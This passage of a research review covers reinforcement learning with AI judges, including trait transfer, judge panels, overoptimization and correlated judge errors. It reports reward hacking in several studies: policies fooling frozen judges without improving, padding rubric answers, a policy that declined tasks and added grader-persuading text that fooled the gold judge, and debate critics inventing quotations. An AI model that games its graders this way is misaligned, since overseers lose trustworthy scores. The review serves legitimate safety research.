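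The scoring rule also makes the hidden signal unusually strong, because subtracting the neutral log-probability removes nearly everything an ordinary judge would respond to and leaves only the love of cats. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge, which read two lists and named the one it preferred. When the judge's love of cats came only from its prompt, the copy trained on its choices preferred cats less than the copy trained on the reversed choices did, on every test question. Judges fine-tuned to love the target animal passed on some preference for lions and pandas, but none for cats.

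In all these experiments, the judge and the policy shared a base model. The paper leaves pairs with different base models to future work.

### Traits hidden in scores

Kim and Choi tested judges with different base models, and detected trait transfer only from judges that shared the policy's base model. Their set-up is also closer to ordinary training, because the policy learned through GRPO from the judge's full score, without the subtraction. Their measurements before and during training suggest why the other judges' traits did not transfer.

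Let *A*(*c*) be the standardised score that GRPO gives to a list *c*. Let *k*(*c*) measure how closely making that list more likely goes together with liking the judge's animal. The first training step then changes the policy's preference by approximately

η Σ *A*(*c*) *k*(*c*),

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the lists in the step. A judge's love of sloths can reach the policy only if the lists that the judge favours are also the ones with a high *k*. The link between them has nothing to do with what sloths are like. Judges of invented syllables favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers leaned towards larger or smaller values depending on the animal.

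Judges from the other family also gave scores that reflected their animal in 45 of the 46 set-ups tested, but the effect appeared on different lists. The part of their scores that reflected the animal correlated at no more than 0.12 with the corresponding part from the policy's own base model. The same was true of judges with 8 billion parameters, even when they came from the policy's family. The scores carried a signal in each case, but rarely one that this policy would respond to.

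To test whether this signal caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had two judges with different favourite animals score every list, then trained on the average of the two scores. The average kept what the judges had in common and removed the difference between them. In both set-ups where they tried this, the transfer disappeared, although the policy changed just as much overall.

Transfer between families may have gone undetected because the comparison used eight pairs of runs per set-up, whereas each set-up with a detected transfer had at least 16. A fairer test pools all the set-ups and matches runs by their starting conditions. In that test, a judge with the same base model as the policy had a clearly larger effect than a judge from another family.

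Even where a trait did transfer, it had little effect on the policy's choices. In the follow-up with judges that preferred rude or harsh answers, the policies' implied choices moved towards the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

### The original proposal for a panel

The idea of combining judges from different families comes from model evaluation. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed scoring models' answers with a panel of diverse smaller models instead of a single judge. Awuni and colleagues cite it as evidence that a diverse jury can outperform an individual judge. Wataoka and colleagues also suggest combining several judges, and giving less weight to any judge that assigns unusually high probability to a particular answer.

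A panel dilutes the bias of any one member. If one judge in a panel of four gives its family an 8.4-point lift, the panel's average rises by about 2 points. In the story-feedback study, a majority vote of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges correlated slightly better with human ratings of how constructive the feedback was (0.38) than any of the three judges did alone (0.34 to 0.36). Stahl and colleagues used this panel only to evaluate the finished models. For the training reward, they used small, purpose-built reward models, which had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings.

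The choice of judges still affects a panel's results. In the audit by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one judge shared a model family with one of the two writers gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change in membership alters some close results, so family preference can't explain all of these differences. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

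The evidence for panels of judges in evaluation applies only partly to training, because the policy can learn to exploit any weakness the judges share. The benefit of a panel therefore depends on whether its judges make different mistakes, and using different model families does not guarantee that.

### What counts as a different family

A model's brand name doesn't reliably show its lineage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carries DeepSeek's name, but DeepSeek made it by training another developer's model, Qwen2.5-32B, on answers written by R1. It is related to Qwen through its weights and to DeepSeek through its training data, and a developer who paired it with a judge from either family could reasonably believe the two were unrelated. Similarly, the judge in *J-Zero* is a Skywork model built on Llama.

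Even careful research can use a judge that is related in this way to a model it scores. To avoid preference leakage, Chen and colleagues chose their three gold judges from different model types than the models under test. But one of the gold judges was DeepSeek-V3, and they later tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They found that the distilled model overrated its own answers by 4.8 points compared with the gold judges. If DeepSeek-V3 also scored those answers slightly too high, the true figure is higher.

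How separate a judge needs to be depends on the problem. For hidden traits, the experiments so far suggest that different base weights are enough, even within a family. Avoiding a preference for familiar text probably requires a different family, and avoiding leakage also requires that the policy did not learn from models related to the judge. Full independence may be impossible, because developers rarely publish everything that went into a model and many models learned from overlapping web text.

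A developer who has the judge's weights can measure directly how predictable the policy's answers are to the judge. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability that each judge assigns to the answers it scores. If a judge assigns much higher probability to the policy's answers than to comparable answers from other models, it may in practice act like a judge from the policy's own family, even if it is labeled as a different one. In their audit, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from a judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families.

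## How fast and how far a policy overfits a fixed judge

The main objection to freezing a judge is that its flaws stay in place long enough for the policy to find them. In the toy model of bold type, even a mild bias in a frozen judge eventually led the policy to use bold type nearly everywhere. The practical harm depends on how long a policy takes to find such flaws and how much true quality it loses by exploiting them.

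### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the gold score peaks and falls while the score from its imitation keeps rising. Their imitations had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

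*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α sets the size of the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(α/β). A policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak has therefore lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked much like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at any given distance.

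The fall in the gold score is more informative than the rise, because it shows that the judge's errors can't have been only independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, and true quality were also normally distributed, training would waste some effort on the noise, but Gao and colleagues show that true quality would still rise whenever the judge's score did. Some of the errors must therefore have become worse on the answers that the policy was moving towards.

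DPO has no separate reward model, but policies trained with it still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the gold judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent win rates from declining.

The amount of data behind a reward model also limits how far it can usefully guide a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves, for a simplified model of training, that

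gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality between answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising and further movement only risks overfitting. With *p* = 0.01, increasing *M* from 10,000 to 1 million raises the limit by just 37%. The proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any others, which is pessimistic about real reward models. Even so, the predicted shape closely fitted experiments in which small reward models learned from a 70-billion-parameter one.

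### Small policies that fooled their judges without improving

Quality doesn't always rise early in training. In October 2026, Wang reported training two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K in 12 pairings with frozen judges. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and gave its verdict without reasoning first. Average accuracy on held-out problems didn't rise by more than 0.04 at any check in any pairing, but the judge accepted more of the policy's answers in all 11 pairings where Wang logged acceptance.

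The table shows the seven judges paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy was 0.33 before training. AUC, also measured before training, is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC | Share of answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
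|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The policy fooled judges with higher AUC less, and lost less accuracy when trained against them. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69. The policy also fooled the larger judge in each family less, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

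Most of the policies' wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. Of 220 accepted answers that the answer key marked as wrong, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. These answers were usually shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected.

To check whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang trained both policies again with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so better labels would have helped it. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges may reflect the short training run or its limited ability. But training with the answer key did not produce the steep drops in the table, so the weaker judges appear to have caused them.

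Accuracy on the training answers overstated how much the policies improved. It rose in 11 of 12 pairings, for example from 0.24 to 0.39 with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But the policy samples its answers with some randomness during training. Wang checked four of the pairings with a rise and found that the policy had mainly become more likely to sample the answer that was already its most likely one. When Wang had the policy give that answer every time, accuracy barely changed.

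Wang also tested whether overfitting speeds up as the policy catches up with its judge in ability. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy, whose judge was six times its size, reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, whose judge was five times its size. If a narrower gap in ability sped up overfitting, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long, because its gap was wider. In this comparison, the judge's quality seems to have mattered more than its lead over the policy.

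Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings can't settle that question. The pairings share judges and policies, and the statistics don't clearly separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap. Each pairing had only two to four runs, with one task, one prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The only judge smaller than its policy was about as good at the problems as the policy was, so the experiments provide little evidence about a weak judge supervising a much stronger policy.

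### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

A judge that grades by rubric gives a verdict on every criterion, so the policy has many small errors to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy under a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and under a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for the gold label.

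Every 25 steps, the study took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Because the panel had to be unanimous, these figures probably understate how often the training judge wrongly marked criteria as met.

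The share of false improvements can rise simply because real ones become rare while false ones continue at the same rate, so a rising share doesn't by itself prove that the policy was finding more ways to fool the judge. Either way, the policy had stopped getting better. On HealthBench, its score under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar pattern with the same judge. Under the strong judge, the score was still rising at the final check. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also overfitted the weak judge, at about the same pace as the smaller one.

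The difference between the judges grew during training. On the untrained policy's answers, false acceptances made up 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria and 4.8% of the strong judge's. On science criteria, they made up 19.8% and 5.5%. During training, the weak judge made about seven times as many false acceptances as the strong judge. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the right point.

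A serious problem remained even with the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% of prompts when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

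The likely cause is what the rubrics left out. A rubric about headaches can list the causes that an answer should mention, but it can't list every false or irrelevant statement that the answer should avoid. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding more material, even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly. Better judging still helped, since overall quality fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on corrected rubrics, so this explanation rests on correlations.

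### Policies that also fooled the gold judge

A judge that reasons before giving its score might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this by training Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the gold judge. Policies eventually overfitted all the non-reasoning judges, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold judge's score generally peaked higher and declined later.

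The reasoning judges only seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's ratings of the policies rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. But a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B was declining the tasks and adding text meant to persuade a grader that this was the right response. It did so consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the trick didn't work.

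The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. GPT-4.1 judged the policy's answers by comparing them with another model's. Because GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, this result doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have caught the trick.

A standard accuracy test would not have distinguished the reasoning judge from the non-reasoning one. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with written rubrics scored 89.7. Policies trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold judge, while those trained with the non-reasoning judge clearly overfitted.

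This may be because the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained under reasoning judges without that step overfitted in the usual way, with falling gold scores. The judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other. The researchers did not test that explanation directly. But their result shows that rising scores from both a training judge and a stronger held-out judge don't prove that answers are improving, so someone needs to read a sample of them.

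### Adding a debate opponent

Another approach is to keep the judge frozen and give it help that improves during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A Gemini 2.5 Flash policy solved competition-style maths problems, and a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were correct. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

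Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 0.726 without the critic, 0.747 with it and 0.773 with the answer key as the reward, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. For a developer without gold labels, keeping accuracy near its peak is arguably more valuable than reaching a higher peak.

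Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. This slower training would delay overfitting even if the critic contributed nothing, but it is less likely to explain the higher peak. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, which suggests that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words. The solver then fooled it much faster. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with a critic alone.

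The critic can overfit the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict honest explanations of subtle errors. Even with the limits, the critic used emphatic formatting and quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it also invented quotations.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Every policy they trained on a judge's verdicts without a critic exploited the judge's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge and Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge held up much better, but those runs lasted only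 a few hundred steps, so they don't rule out the hypothesis.

### Predicting overfitting before training

If a developer could predict which flaw a policy will exploit, they could fix it before paying for training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest a simple calculation. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer. They define a flaw's exposure as

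answers per training step × share of answers that trigger the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It triggers flaw A in 0.2% of them, and the judge accepts 90% of those. It triggers flaw B in 3%, and the judge accepts 30% of those. The exposure is about 0.5 accepted answers per step for A and 2.3 for B, so the policy should exploit B first, even though the judge is far more vulnerable to A.

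Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, seven judges and 14 known types of empty answer, which contain no real mathematics but which some judges accept. The untrained policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so they added examples to its fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type of empty answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

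Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which happened after the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for that type of answer. In six further runs with only two types of empty answer in the fine-tuning data, the predictions recorded before training were correct about which flaw the policy would exploit first and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

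The method covers only flaws that the developer already knows about, and it predicts only which one the policy will exploit first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning flaw with a rule in two runs, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. This weakens one argument for freezing the judge. A rule against a known flaw does keep working from round to round, but the policy may quickly find another flaw.

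Predicting how much a policy will fool its judge is harder. Wang screened eight possible measures, chose the most promising and committed in advance to its predictions for three new judges. That measure predicted no better than AUC, and three judges were too few to show which measure was better.

### What sets the speed and the depth

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study it describes, a policy trained with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A consistent error can do far more damage while barely affecting a judge's measured accuracy. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a judge with 97.9% accuracy on the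 policy's ordinary answers had a flaw that the policy exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

The policy's room for error sets an upper limit on the damage, as Zhou's formula shows, and it also affects the speed. All the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues observed came from hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. GRPO helps explain why, because it gives an answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only +0.58 if it is one of six. A false acceptance therefore has much more influence when the policy produces few correct answers. Developers can't simply drop the hard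 problems, because those are often the ones a policy can learn most from.

How soon a policy starts to exploit a judge's mistake depends largely on how often it encounters that mistake. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about three-quarters of early training answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. The policy therefore had roughly 13 false acceptances to learn from among the 64 answers in each step, right from the start. Rarer tricks can enter through fine-tuning data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

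Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a flaw, so a short trial without problems is weak evidence that a judge is safe. In another study in the survey, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The trick that fooled the reasoning judges and their gold judge took even longer to appear. If each round of iterative training continues from the previous weights, the relevant length is the total over all rounds.

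Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is hidden. A shrinking difference means the policy increasingly answers as if it could see the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not reveal that peak. The method costs far less than asking three frontier models to check every criterion, but it needs a written rubric, and each main run used only one random seed.

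## Whether judges from different families make different mistakes

A second judge can correct the first only on answers that the first misjudges and the second judges correctly. Rotations and panels both depend on having enough such answers.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose *k* judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of their average error is then

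(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

If the errors are independent, φ is 0 and averaging divides the variance by *k*. Otherwise the panel is only as good, by this measure, as a smaller number of independent judges. That effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and with a mean correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

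The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Using judges from different families helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, although the panel contained only two same-developer pairs. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

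Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, whose answer pairs have clearer labels. The effective number describes the variance of an average, so a value near two doesn't mean that any two judges could replace all nine.

### What averaging can remove

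*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models before panels of chat models became common. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), these studies found that ensembles often reduced overoptimization. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before they were trained as reward models. But *Helping or Herding?* also found failures that every member shared and that a policy could still exploit.

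Afrin and Shihab explain this limit by splitting each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part of its own. Averaging *J* judges leaves an error variance of

common variance + own variance / *J*.

The judges' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around their average, is (*J* − 1)/*J* times the variance of the part of the error specific to each judge, and does not depend on the common part. The table applies these formulas to four judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

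| Common share of error variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.1 |

The panel whose judges agree most is the least reliable, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the wrong panel.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal a common error. If every judge overrates bold type by half a point, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if bold type really made answers half a point better. A developer needs accurate gold labels to tell these cases apart. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the gold labels look just like an error shared by all the judges, so studies with noisy labels can overstate how much the judges' errors overlap.

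Searching harder for a high score also uses up the benefit of averaging. If a developer samples *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which the panel overrates it is at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

where *v* is the error variance of the average. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and that the panel doesn't overrate every answer to the prompt equally. With 16 answers, the limit is 1.75 for the panel with a 40% common share and 1.26 for the panel with 5%. With 256 answers, the limit for the better panel rises to 1.79. The extra search has cancelled the advantage of having more independent judges.

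In a small test with 32 candidate answers per problem, averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using the judges individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. However, it had no clear advantage over the best single judge, and the model writing the answers was right only about 3% of the time.

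### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models become more alike as they improve, panels will become less useful just when developers need them most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined existing benchmark results for 71 models. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed at random. This agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. In a larger collection of 349 models, sharing a developer or an architecture each added about 7 points, but more accurate models still agreed more on their errors.

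Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. The formula is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that they would do so if each were right at its usual rate, independently of the other, and spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A score of 0 means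 the models agree only as often as expected, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

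CAPA could overstate how similar models' mistakes are, for two reasons. Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so two unrelated models may both choose the same one. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. CAPA has also been applied here only to multiple-choice questions, whereas judges mostly grade free text.

Nine judges did, however, give higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike. This result is correlational, but it directly supports getting labels from a model that makes different mistakes.

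A later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested judges by having each one pick the better answer in the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
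| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three different developers, yet their errors were more alike than those of three models from one developer. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models. Their panel was still the most accurate, so anyone choosing a panel by effective number would have picked a less accurate one. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

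Studies disagree about which models make similar mistakes. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a 2026 test of common sense, the weaker open-weight models shared the most failures and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. But the test measured raw overlap, which is high for any two models that fail often. If two models each fail 80% of the questions, they must both fail at least 60% of them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini in how their answers deviated on 62 questions, although models from the same two families were the most correlated pair in Kohli's test. The similarity between two judges seems to depend heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it.

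### How much a different family helps

Correlation is only part of what determines whether two judges make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the exact formula. If two judges accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and φ is the correlation between their errors, both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

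The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading and open-weight judges, compared with 0.44 between those of two leading judges. By the same formula, using the groups' averages, an open-weight judge would still repeat roughly 43% of a leading judge's errors, while a second leading judge would repeat about 50%. The open-weight judges were wrong on about 34% of pairs, and a judge that errs that often repeats many of a stronger judge's errors by chance, even when the correlation is low.

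Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of family using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They took each model's judgment of a claim from a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

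If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each judge's false-acceptance rate from 20% to 17% instead has about the same effect. So a developer would gain little by switching to a different family if the new judge were even slightly less accurate. These figures come from probes on fixed claims, not from judges grading a policy. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model grades another's answers.

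Evidence from other tasks also suggests that family is a poor guide to whether models make different mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values, and errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than across them. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial scoring model that Lee and colleagues had used as a reward.

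Pairwise correlations can also miss the errors that matter most to a panel. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of answers. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on 25%. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the others is, they are never all wrong together. The effective number of judges is 3 in every case.

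In Chen's data, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a panel can't help on problems that every model fails.

A developer can choose a panel by comparing how the models behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of models' answers to the same open-ended prompts. Two texts with a similar structure compress into a smaller combined file. With corrections for length and the mix of characters, this measure predicted which of 38 models would share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five chosen to be diverse by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than panels whose members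 were just as accurate. The method needs no gold labels, but Tieman and Markou tested it on models answering questions, not on judges.

Contradictions offer another check that needs no gold labels. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to put a lower bound on the shared error rate. The check misses every case in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that judges are independent.

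### A policy that fooled three families

The error correlations above come from questions and answers that no policy had optimised against the judges. Zhou tested the case where a policy has trained against a judge, using the self-judging loop on GSM8K in which the pass rate rose to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

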